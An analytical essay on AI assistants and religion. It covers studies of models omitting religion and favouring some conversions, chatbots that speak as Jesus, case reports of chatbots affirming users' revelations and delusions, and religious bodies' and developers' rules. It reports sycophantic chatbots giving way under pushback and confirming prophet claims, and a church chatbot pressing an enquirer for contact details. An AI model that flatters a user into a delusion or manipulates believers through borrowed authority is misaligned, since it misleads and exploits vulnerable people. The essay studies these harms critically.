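Suppose the widow asks an assistant how to get through her first Christmas alone, and it suggests a grief group, a therapist and a long walk. This is sensible advice, but if she is a lapsed Catholic who might have found comfort at midnight Mass, the assistant has made her slightly less likely to go, without telling her anything false. She also can't easily notice what it left out.

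Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers from four religious universities: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. They began with 343 questions on subjects such as grief, infidelity and honesty. Of these, 205 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the rest came from researchers and faith communities. 1,125 US adults each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

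The researchers kept the 150 questions with the widest gap between people's expectations and what models wrote. They asked 27 models each question once, with no information about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the 27, then checked every answer for religious content and found some in about 8% of answers on average. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives examples from across the range.

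| Subject of the question | People expected religion in the answer | Models mentioned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The choice of questions makes these gaps look larger than they would be in ordinary use. The benchmark uses the 150 questions with the widest gaps out of 343. That is reasonable for showing developers where to improve, but the results can't be used to estimate how often models leave out religion in general. In an earlier step, a language model was also instructed to keep only questions that probably couldn't be answered fully without religion or spirituality. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because models rarely mentioned religion across the full 343 questions either.

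The survey is also a weak standard for what an assistant should write. It asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, not a chatbot's reply, and the typical rating was about 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe". People can expect religion to come up without wanting it to. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years. Few astronomy teachers would call this an omission, but the paper does because many people expected religion in the answer.

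An answer got full marks if it mentioned religion at all, even just by naming a faith or suggesting a talk with a rabbi. This makes the low scores more striking, but it also means that a high score wouldn't show that an answer was good, since a model could get full marks by telling an atheist to pray about his divorce. The checker may also have missed some mentions. One answer that the paper prints as containing no religion ends by suggesting a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or trusted mentor.

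Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as relevant to abstract questions about death and meaning but neglect it in practical troubles such as grief. Their results don't clearly support this, because grief had the highest rate of religious mentions in the breakdown above. Their broader finding, that assistants usually answer as though a user had no faith when she says nothing about it, is better supported. The researchers suspect that this is a by-product of training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice, and don't take it as evidence of hostility to religion. They did not test what happens when the user mentions that she is Catholic, which might close much of the gap.

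### Leaning towards some faiths

A second study from the consortium, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), looked at what models write once a user has raised religion. A simulated user told a model that he had belonged to one group all his life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The researchers tested 20 models on every move between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, in both directions (14 × 13 = 182 conversions). GPT-5.4 scored each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

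For each group, the researchers subtracted the average score for leaving from the average score for joining. If a model's replies scored an average of 5 with people who wanted to become Catholic and 4 with Catholics who wanted to leave, its preference for Catholicism would be +1. By this measure, all 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, they also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

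"Disfavoured" is a relative term here. Every conversion means leaving one group and joining another, so a model's 14 preferences must add up to zero, and it can't favour some groups without disfavouring others. Models generally encouraged people who wanted to become atheists, but they gave even more encouragement to atheists who wanted to find a faith. By contrast, they gave little support to people who wanted to become Jehovah's Witnesses and a lot to those who wanted to leave.

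The two studies therefore suggest that calling AI secular is too simple. An assistant that never mentions church to a grieving widow may still warmly encourage an atheist who says he feels drawn to one.

Axios called these patterns "bias", but Israelsen and colleagues decline to use that word for them. They point out that religions differ in how open they are to newcomers, how much they demand of members and how hard it is to leave. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6's response included a warning that former members report finding it very hard psychologically to leave. If that is accurate, someone thinking of joining would want to know it, and leaving it out just to treat religions alike would serve that person badly.

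Models also disagreed about the same religion, which differences between religions can't explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it. The religions involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores, and differences between models, including how each treated particular religions, accounted for another 36%. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of every kind, while the others tended to encourage them. The researchers suspect that developers' later training is responsible, since the models' original training data probably overlap a great deal. If so, people's choice of assistant affects the religious advice they get, and they have no obvious way of finding out how.

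The scores are fairly reliable, but they were checked on only 28 of the replies. GPT-5.4's scores came within a point of the consensus of six human raters 88% of the time. On average, it rated Gemini's replies as more encouraging than people did, although it sometimes scored advice to blend two faiths as discouraging where people saw encouragement. Its instructions also described the task as looking for bias, which may have affected its scores. In a test with three models and four groups, changing the wording of the question shifted the results only slightly.

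Most importantly, the researchers did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Outright advocacy was rare, and they mostly found subtle cues, such as calling a conversion "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Grok 4.20 was the exception, strongly encouraging or discouraging conversion in more than 20% of its replies for every group. Few people convert because of one message. A bias could matter more to someone who discusses his doubts with the same assistant for a year, but the study covered only single replies to a user with no earlier conversations.

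### Borrowed sacred authority

If a widow asks an ordinary assistant whether God forgives her for losing her temper at the hospital, it will probably explain what Christians believe about forgiveness. A chatbot that plays Jesus can tell her, "I forgive you." Both replies come from a language model, but she may have spent her life learning to trust and obey Jesus, and the company behind the chatbot benefits from that trust without having earned it.

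Products of this kind get their authority from different sources. Bharath reports that the Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that answers from a database of his teachings, and that "Digital Deepak" draws on the talks and writings of the self-help author Deepak Chopra. Both men are alive and can correct a chatbot that misrepresents them, but nobody can check with Jesus whether an app represents him accurately. One app that speaks as Jesus, Text With Jesus, now also gives voicemail-style spoken replies, according to Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus launches voicemail-style audio responses from biblical figures* (2026). Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening*, describes AI-generated figures that rely on looking like religious teachers rather than on a famous name.

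According to Zheng and colleagues, the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, but a public backlash led it to drop the clerical title within two days. The AI could still answer questions about doctrine, but it no longer seemed to have a priest's power to absolve sins.

Chatbots that borrow the authority of a religious figure are most worrying when they ask users for something. *Religiöse Chatbots* (Gross-Hohnacker, 2026) describes an AI Jesus that promises comfort at the push of a button and asks for money and personal data. A believer may find it harder to refuse a request from Jesus than a subscription offer from a software company, even if she knows that the company wrote both.

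There is little evidence on how much a sacred name adds to an AI's influence. In Lucerne, Switzerland, an AI in a chapel's confessional held about 900 conversations between August and October 2024, and two thirds of participants called the experience spiritual, according to *MessAIah*. But people who step into a confessional to talk to an AI are probably open to such an experience, and the setting may have contributed as much as the software. By contrast, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in 2023 that robot preachers seemed less credible than human ones and weakened listeners' religious commitment. None of these studies gave believers the same advice from "Jesus" and from an ordinary assistant to see how many followed it, which would measure the effect of the name.

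### Confirming a private revelation

In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She asked the chatbot to help her find a digital version of him. At first it warned that it could never replace him and that downloading his mind was impossible. When she persisted, it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It also reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She needed hospital treatment. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

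In other accounts, users come to believe they have a mission. *Rolling Stone* reported in May 2025 on a mechanic in Idaho who had started using ChatGPT for help at work. His wife said it told him that his questions had brought it to life and gave him the title "spark bearer". Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined 17 reported cases that year and found that people often believed they had received a revelation about reality or that the AI was conscious or divine.

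These accounts and what researchers know about chatbots suggest how such a belief can grow:

1. Someone brings the chatbot an experience that feels significant, such as a coincidence, a dream or a sense that a dead person is near. This needn't be a symptom of anything. In a study of 293 widowed people in Wales that the doctor Dewi Rees published in 1971, almost half had sensed, seen, heard or felt their dead spouse.
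2. The chatbot goes along with her interpretation. This is especially likely with spiritual subjects, where Anthropic found its highest rate of sycophancy.
3. Its reply becomes a premise for the rest of the conversation. A language model takes in the earlier messages each time it writes a new one, and tends to stay consistent with them. When Anthropic tests new models, it starts them partway through conversations in which an older model flattered the user, because this makes it harder for them to change direction.
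4. If the chatbot expresses doubt, she objects and it may give way. Across all personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user didn't.
5. She treats each new agreement as further evidence, and may trust the chatbot more than relatives who disagree. If she also stays up all night talking to it, lack of sleep can make her thinking worse.

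Repeated agreement from a chatbot can badly mislead a user who reasons correctly but makes one wrong assumption about the chatbot. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that God has chosen her as a prophet, or odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is four times as likely to agree if this is true as if it is false, so each agreement should multiply her odds by four. After three agreements, her odds are 64 to 99, or a 39% chance, and after four they are 256 to 99, or 72%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be at 1%.

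A chatbot and its user can form a loop in which the chatbot adapts to the user, the user becomes more certain, and her next messages give it more to agree with. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues (2025) call this a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A chatbot that speaks as Jesus could strengthen the loop, because its agreement would seem to come from the source of the user's revelation.

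When judging whether a belief is a delusion, psychiatrists usually consider whether it is ordinary in the person's religion or culture. A revelation isn't a delusion just because it is private or strange to an outsider. If someone tells her congregation that God has spoken to her, people who share her faith can still question her claim. A chatbot conversation has no such audience. Online communities may provide one, but Huang and colleagues found that Reddit users' responses could either challenge or legitimise what people got from their chatbots.

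Nobody knows how often any of this happens. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been more than half a million people. That figure covers every kind of delusion and includes people who were already ill. Sharma and colleagues found Claude affirming some users' claims to be prophets, but didn't count those cases separately. Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. He and his colleagues later searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, including some with delusions. This is probably an undercount, because doctors who don't ask about chatbot use won't record it.

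It is even harder to establish whether chatbots cause psychosis. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so about 225,000 of them would be expected to develop one within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would talk to it about their new beliefs, and some of those beliefs would be religious, as they often were before chatbots existed. Mania can also make people sleep less and talk more, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom rather than a cause. Chat records from the weeks before someone fell ill could help show which came first, but researchers would need patients or companies to share them.

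## Should an AI act as a spiritual guide?

Many religious leaders don't want AI to guide people's spiritual lives, partly because no religious authority oversees a chatbot. A priest who encouraged a parishioner's belief that she was a prophet, for example, would have to answer to his bishop. But spiritual guides explain what a tradition teaches, keep people company in grief or doubt, rule on what someone ought to do, and perform rites. An argument against giving an AI one of these jobs may be weak against giving it another.

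### Must a guide believe?

The most common objection is that a machine has no beliefs or life experience. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK for Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), and one of them, a Buddhist, said that a robot can't experience suffering. Farhan (2025), a Jordanian mufti (a scholar qualified to rule on Islamic law), makes a more religious version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that God helps a devout mufti reach the right ruling, and he asks how such inspiration could descend on "a lifeless machine".

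Explaining a religion doesn't seem to require faith. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still learn about evolution from her. In the same way, an accurate chatbot could teach the widow what Catholics believe about purgatory.

Even rites may not depend on the faith of the person who performs them. In the fourth century the Donatists, a Christian movement in North Africa, held that sacraments from priests who had betrayed the faith were invalid. Augustine replied that sacraments come from Christ, so a bad priest can't invalidate them, and the Catholic Church adopted his view.

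The objection is much stronger when a guide speaks from experience. If a chaplain tells the widow that he couldn't pray for a year after his own wife died, she learns that someone has got through what she is facing. A chatbot that wrote the same sentence would be deceiving her. It could honestly tell her what bereaved believers have written, but not speak as one of them. It also shouldn't promise to pray for her, because its prayers would always be empty. *SPIRIT* (Smith, Bezabih and colleagues, 2026) quotes a religious leader who felt that some people who write "I'll pray for you" on Facebook mean it, while others type "empty prayers" out of duty.

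### Eighteen chaplains build chatbots

Chaplains give spiritual and emotional support in places such as hospitals, prisons and universities, often to people who don't share their faith or have none. Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, asked 18 university chaplains from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to build chatbots with a tool for customising ChatGPT. Each chaplain made one for students in general and three for invented students: Maya, whose sense of identity was shifting; Leo, who was grieving; and Samira, who had questions about faith. The chaplains then tested their chatbots by writing as a student might. The researchers interviewed them before and after, and sorted 82 excerpts from the sessions into four themes.

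| Theme | Excerpts | What the chaplains try to do | What they found in the chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listening | 17 | Say little, and show with a look or a silence that they have heard | Instant replies and no silence |
| Connecting | 25 | Build trust through tone of voice, body language and the room itself | Good advice, but no sense of another person |
| Carrying | 25 | Share the student's burden and take responsibility for what they say | Nobody to share the burden or answer for the advice |
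| Wanting | 15 | Have no agenda and ask for nothing | Long replies and constant requests for more information |

One Norwegian chaplain complained that a chatbot answers "I recently lost my mother" with 300 words. A developer could fix that with shorter replies and fewer questions. Getting a chatbot to stay silent is harder, because most chatbots reply to every message. "Carrying" is harder still, because no instruction can make a chatbot answerable for what it writes. A company can be answerable, but it doesn't know that the conversation took place.

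Some of the chaplains were cautiously optimistic. One thought it might be a good thing that the chatbot's politeness had made her forget for a moment that it was a machine. Another said that some young people had talked to Snapchat's AI before booking an appointment with her, and that it seemed to have helped them. Because they still came to see her, she thought something was missing. But those who got all they needed from it would have had no reason to book.

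The study provides useful evidence of what chaplains think good care involves, but much weaker evidence of whether chatbots can provide it. Eighteen chaplains from one region, recruited partly through their own networks, can't represent the profession, and chaplains have an interest in believing that their work needs a human. The participants had little experience with ChatGPT and had about five minutes for each chatbot. No real students took part. Wester and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and note that other research has found people perceive AI as more compassionate than humans.

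### Does presence need a body?

A rabbi told Fenton and Shannahan that a bot can't hold someone's hand at the end of their life. A friend on the telephone can't either, but people value those calls. Smith and colleagues studied how spiritual care works at a distance by interviewing 22 American chaplains and other providers of spiritual care. They also re-analysed 2019 workshops with 34 patients, carers, clinicians, religious leaders and staff of CaringBridge, a website where people share news of a serious illness.

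Their framework, SPIRIT, lists three things that people need before spiritual care can help them: openness to it, a safe space, and the ability to recognise and express what they need. It then gives designers six matters to consider:

- loving presence, meaning calm and undivided attention
- help with finding meaning in what has happened
- how much technology is appropriate
- where the people are
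- how well they know each other
- when the care should reach them

Participants stressed presence most, and several thought a person could be present from a distance. One described a dying man whose daughter sat beside him while someone prayed for him by video from the Western Wall in Jerusalem.

This answers the claim that presence needs a body, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can be present. In the Jerusalem story, a person was praying at the other end of the video call. The workshops also took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and CaringBridge connects people with one another. SPIRIT therefore supports online care by humans more clearly than care by AI. A chatbot can still do well on some of SPIRIT's points. It is available at two in the morning, and it might help a patient put her needs into words before she sees a chaplain. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play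 God?* (2025) similarly suggests AI tools that help patients explain their spiritual needs to doctors.

### Who makes someone a guide?

Religious authority requires more than knowledge. A speaker for 18Forty, a Jewish media organisation, says that a rabbi's authority comes from the community he leads, not from a diploma. Scribe Quarterly (2025) describes a view that it comes from a person's teachers and proven skill in reasoning, and asks where a chatbot would get either. On both views, training a model on rabbinic texts can't make it a rabbi, however well it answers questions.

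A community could, however, choose to recognise a machine. In May 2026, monks of the Korean Buddhist Jogye Order held a ceremony in Seoul to "ordain" a robot named Gabi, WFMD reports. A monk asked the robot whether it would devote itself to the Buddha, and it said it would. Jundo Cohen, a Zen teacher, had already ordained an AI called Emi Jido as a novice priest, according to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. Ordaining a machine gives it a title without giving it years of study under a teacher or a community that has watched it behave well.

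Religious communities can also refuse to accept some uses of AI. The main Sikh governing body has banned generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. The makers of a chatbot called KhalsaGPT have stopped active work on it, citing the risk of wrong answers on sensitive religious matters.

Official approval doesn't guarantee good conduct, though. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria, had every right to authorise its "Apostle Stephen" chatbot, but the chatbot still treated an enquirer as a sales lead. When Fenton asked it for details of congregations in Coventry, it required his name, email address and phone number first. He declined, and it led him through a prayer for salvation and then asked for his contact details again.

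Communal authority is most valuable when something goes wrong. In Public Square Magazine's *When the Faithful Ask AI for Help*, Scott Lyon proposes "governed AI", which would answer only from materials a religious community has approved and send users to clergy when it reaches its limits. Named people would trace and correct its errors. Lyon runs Solace, a company that sells AI systems to churches, so he would profit from the idea. His proposal is still a reasonable reply to the complaint that nobody is accountable for what a chatbot says. But it works only for people who accept the community's authority, and someone with doubts about her church may not want answers the church has approved.

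### Rites

Some traditions have explicit rules about who can perform a rite. Catholics can receive absolution only from a priest, and the Vatican said in 2002 that there are no sacraments on the internet, so even a human priest can't give absolution by email. Catholic.com's AI "priest" offered absolution before it lost its title, after hearing a user's confession, but the absolution was invalid under Catholic rules. Baptism is less restricted. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even a non-Christian, if they intend to do what the Church does. A machine could pour the water, but it is hard to see how it could have that intention.

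Jewish authorities had a similar dispute when machines began to make matzah, the unleavened bread for Passover, because someone must make it with the right intention. Some rabbis accepted machine-made matzah, reasoning that the person who starts the machine can supply that intention.

Many Buddhists are more relaxed about machines conducting rites. Tricycle describes a long tradition of such machines, from Tibetan prayer wheels to solar-powered lamps that recite a mantra at gravestones. So only some rites in some traditions need a person. A developer can't settle by general argument which ones do, and should follow the rules of the tradition concerned. If a Catholic asks a chatbot for absolution, the chatbot should tell her that it can't absolve her but a priest can.

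### The case for an AI guide

The best argument for AI guidance is that many people have no good alternative. Smith and colleagues report that there aren't enough spiritual care providers to meet the need. Seiji Kumagai co-developed a Buddhist chatbot and spoke at the launch of a plan to let 100 to 200 monks in Bhutan try it. He said it could also bring teachings to people in Japan, where he expects the number of temples to fall (The Japan Times, 2025). Cohen founded his online Zen community in 2006 for people who couldn't travel to a centre, including older practitioners and parents of small children.

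A housebound person may not need an AI, since she can practise with other people online, as members of Cohen's community do. The case for using an AI is stronger for someone who wants help when nobody is awake, or who has reason to avoid clergy. A woman whose pastor told her to stay with a violent husband may want to know what else her faith teaches about marriage before she speaks to another pastor. The Chennai family who turned to ChatGPT after a guru's cruel answer were in a similar position.

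AI can also help people study. Several Orthodox rabbis in Jewish Action's *When Rabbis Meet AI* use it to translate, format source sheets and test ideas. One of them, Jason Weiner, calls ChatGPT a *chavruta*, or study partner. But they don't trust it to provide sources. When Yitzi Genack asked for texts for a class, he got a paragraph attributed to a well-known collection of rulings, with an exact citation, but the paragraph wasn't in the book. A beginner without the book couldn't have checked.

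Privacy is a reason both for and against using an AI as a spiritual guide. Kyoto University's robot monk, Buddharoid, is meant to answer questions that people hesitate to ask another human, according to The Express Tribune's *“Buddharoid” blends AI, ritual in bid to aid Japan's ageing temples* (2026). A man in a small village might tell a chatbot about an affair because his priest also knows his wife. This helps him keep the affair from his neighbours, but the chatbot's maker may have a record of what he wrote.

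### What chaplains and clergy owe

Clergy often have stricter duties of confidence than therapists. A Catholic priest may never reveal what he hears in confession, even to prevent a crime, and the Church excommunicates a priest who directly reveals it. Priests in the Church of Sweden have an absolute duty of silence about confession and private pastoral conversations. A Swedish chaplain in Wester and colleagues' study contrasted this duty with ChatGPT, which she noted remembers what people enter and offers no "absolute code of silence". Other clergy may break confidence in some circumstances, and many must report child abuse. The code of ethics that North American chaplaincy associations adopted in 2004 lets chaplains disclose a confidence for reasons such as safety or a legal requirement.

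The duty also affects clergy who use AI themselves. Two of the rabbis in Jewish Action are designing prompts for Google's Gemini so that it will, for example, remind a rabbi to phone a mourner every other day. This is a good use of AI because the mourner gets more of the rabbi's time, but the rabbi has to enter the mourner's name and circumstances into a company's system. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints forbids its members to put confidential information into AI tools that the Church doesn't provide or manage.

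Chaplains and clergy differ most in whether they try to persuade people. A minister preaches to people who came to hear her, and many churches expect her to seek converts. A hospital chaplain meets patients who didn't choose her and may be frightened or dying, so the same code tells chaplains not to impose their own beliefs. Participants in Smith and colleagues' research also saw imposing one's beliefs as a barrier to care. A chaplain may still pray with a patient who asks her to.

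A general-purpose assistant is much like the chaplain, because it serves people of every faith who mostly came for something else. A church's own chatbot is closer to the minister and may argue for the church's beliefs, as long as users know whose chatbot it is. Neither should demand a user's phone number before giving an address.

### Where religious bodies stand

Most religious bodies that have taken a position accept AI as a tool but not as a replacement, though they disagree about what it would replace.

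In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's 2026 World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warns that chatbots which are always available and excessively "affectionate" can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". His main concern is that if we replace friends with systems that reflect us, we lose the chance to meet people who are different from ourselves. He doesn't reject the technology and writes of a possible "alliance" with it, but he wants regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. Such regulation would be paternalistic if applied to competent adults.

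Pope Leo XIV returned to AI in his first encyclical, a letter of formal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released it ten days later. Fenton and Shannahan report that the encyclical describes AI as never truly neutral, because AI takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, and that it calls for "disarming" AI so that AI doesn't dominate humanity.

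Latter-day Saint leaders are most concerned about revelation. Their handbook, updated in December 2025, allows members to use AI for research, editing and translation, but not in place of the personal effort and inspiration that go into a talk, prayer or blessing (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). It also tells leaders not to rely on AI for advice to members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. Gerrit Gong, a church apostle, said in a June 2026 video that AI "can answer questions, but it cannot answer prayers" (Deseret News (2026)). He has also called for AI with moral grounding, and for tests of whether models portray religions accurately.

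Muslim authorities have focused on who may issue a fatwa. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, rules in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that Muslims may not rely on AI to obtain one. In January 2026 it ruled that they may not rely on AI to interpret the Quran either (Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026)). It argues partly that current systems make mistakes and can't weigh local custom and the questioner's circumstances, which better models might overcome. It also argues that a mufti must be an upright Muslim who is accountable under religious law, which would exclude even a model that never made a mistake.

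Egypt's Grand Mufti nevertheless wants to "harmoniously integrate" AI into the issuing of fatwas, as he writes in Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*. Farhan reconciles the two positions by allowing a mufti to use AI to find earlier opinions and draft a ruling, much as he uses books, while requiring him to make the ruling himself. Governments have had mixed success with such projects. The United Arab Emirates dropped its "Virtual Ifta'" programme within two years, according to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*.

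No single body can speak for all Jews. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved a paper by Rabbi Daniel Nevins. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins summarises its conclusion that AI may help people make momentous decisions but a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. Menachem Penner, who heads an association of Orthodox rabbis, told Jewish Action that congregants can find a thousand classes online but only their rabbi can sit with them in their time of need. He advises rabbis who must choose between a hospital visit and preparing a talk to let AI start the talk so that they can make the visit. Rabbi Ben Newman, who wrote a book about AI, compares the hostility he met from some colleagues to earlier resistance to printing and radio sermons. The comparison is limited because a chatbot composes sermons itself instead of transmitting a rabbi's,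 as radio does.

Buddhists, especially in East Asia, have been quicker to adopt AI. In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) writes that both lay people and monastics there have embraced it pragmatically. The terms in her title mean "skilful means" and "spiritual friend", and many people would more readily call a chatbot the first than the second. She adds that Buddhists mostly use systems built by others and have done much less to shape them.

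### The neutrality problem

An assistant that raises religion unasked may be proselytising, but one that never does so treats a secular outlook as the norm. Researchers who measured what models leave out found that the models behaved roughly in this second way. Smith and colleagues argue that technology designers who avoid religion bias their products towards supposedly "secular" values.

An AI assistant that doesn't mention religion favours a secular outlook when many people would look to religion for an answer, as they do after a death. It isn't promoting atheism if it leaves religion out while fixing a spreadsheet.

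A rough calculation shows when an AI should ask users whether they want a religious answer. Suppose 40% of grieving users would welcome one. Leaving religion out makes the answer 5 points worse for each of them, including it makes the answer 5 points worse for each of the others, and asking first makes it 1 point worse for everyone. Asking is then the best choice, with an average loss of 1 point, compared with 2 for leaving religion out and 3 for including it.

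| Subject | Share who would welcome religion | Average cost of silence | Average cost of raising it | Average cost of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grief | 40% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A tax return | 1% | 0.05 | 4.95 | 1 |

In this calculation, asking the user first works best in a conversation about grief, and not raising spirituality works best in one about tax. The numbers are invented, and the real harms vary. Few people would mind a passing mention of a memorial service, but trying to convert a mourner wrongs her even if most other users would have liked it. The calculation still shows why one rule for every conversation would work badly.

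Describing a religion from the outside can also fail to be neutral. Lyon asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. It said the answer depends on the definition, and that Latter-day Saints say yes while Catholic, Orthodox and mainstream Protestant churches say no. Lyon objects that this isn't an open question for a Latter-day Saint. But DeepSeek's answer was a fair account of the dispute, and a plain "yes" would have taken sides against the other churches. An assistant can't satisfy everyone, but it can reduce the problem by making clear whose view it is giving.

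### "Does my father forgive me?"

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose assistant whether his dead father forgives him. His father died in March, and they hadn't spoken for two years. The assistant could respond in four ways.

| Approach | What it might write |
| --- | --- |
| Silence about religion | Guilt is common after a death, and writing his father a letter may help |
| Asking first | Does he think of his father as still with him in some way, or is he wondering what his father would have said? |
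| Answering within his tradition | What his faith teaches about the dead and about making amends |
| Referral | A chaplain, or someone who knew his father, might help him think about it |

Suppose a man asks an AI whether his dead father forgives him. If he isn't religious and means "would he have forgiven me?", an answer that leaves out religion would suit him. But if he believes that his father is alive with God, advice about guilt doesn't answer his question. "He can't forgive you now, but you can forgive yourself" would be worse, because it sounds kind and neutral but assumes that the dead are gone.

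Asking first follows a common model in hospitals, where staff ask about a patient's beliefs, assess her needs and refer her to a chaplain. It also helps people who can't easily say what they need. But a man in distress may not want to answer questions about his religious history, and the chaplains disliked chatbots that kept asking for more information. After a sentence or two about his loss, one question is enough, and he should be free to ignore it.

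If he says he is Jewish, the assistant can tell him that Maimonides, the medieval legal authority, addressed almost this case. Someone who has wronged a person who then died should bring ten people to the grave and confess there. A Catholic can pray for his father and take his own guilt to confession. A Muslim can ask God to forgive his father and give to charity on his behalf. These answers give the man something to do, which general comfort may not. But the assistant may get the teaching wrong, and members of the same faith disagree about it. Religious teaching can also hurt. One chaplain tested the chatbot for Samira with a message from a Christian who couldn't forgive her alcoholic father, although she had read in the Bible that she should. Repeating the commandment would only add to her guilt.

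Referring him to a person acknowledges what an AI lacks, but an assistant that offers nothing else leaves him alone until morning. The referral might also send him back to a congregation that treated him badly. It works better as a suggestion at the end of a real answer, unless he seems to be in danger, in which case getting him to a person comes first.

The approaches therefore work best in combination. The assistant can respond briefly to his grief, ask one question, give an answer that names the tradition it comes from, and suggest someone to talk to. None of these approaches allows the assistant to tell him that his father forgives him. A chatbot that imitated the father could write "I forgive you", but the words would come from a company's software. A chaplain doesn't know the answer either, though she can sit with him while he wonders. His aunt may know more, because she might remember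 what his father said about him during those two years.

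## What limits have developers set, and do their models keep to them?

The rules a developer writes for its assistant partly determine how it answers a man who asks whether his dead father forgives him. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules, and both admit that their models don't always follow them. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of the document's ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

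### The written rules

Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026). OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and introduced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The companion platform Character.AI has community guidelines and a series of safety announcements.

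| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Character.AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden | Manipulating users against their interests; denying being an AI to someone who sincerely asks; fostering reliance that isn't in the person's interest | Tuning replies for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user; encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Explicit sexual content; promoting self-harm; open-ended chat for under-18s |
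| Encouraged | Emotional support, with an interest in the person's other sources of support | Supporting real-world relationships; helping people reflect | Treating what characters say as fiction |
| Left to businesses | Whether to offer a relationship persona | How their own product behaves, within OpenAI's limits | – |
| Left to users | Whether to hear suggestions of professional help, if there are no signs of risk | Many defaults, which they can override | What the characters they create are like |

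Character.AI's rules mostly cover content and deal much less with how attached adults become, which is the main subject of the other two companies' wellbeing rules.

Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If the widow would be content, on reflection, to write to Claude every night, Claude can support her while showing that it cares whether she has other people to talk to. This standard is close to Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness, because her conversations with Claude may have shaped what she endorses.

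They also decided against some obvious rules, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't help would learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A user who says she only wants to vent can therefore turn these suggestions off.

Companies that build products on Claude can have it play a friend or a partner "within the bounds of honesty", but it is hard to say what honesty requires of a boyfriend persona. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. "I missed you" is performative if the user set up the game and still sees it as a game, but a lonely person may gradually stop seeing it that way. Claude is supposed to break character if the role-play seems to be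 harming the user, which it can do only if it notices the harm.

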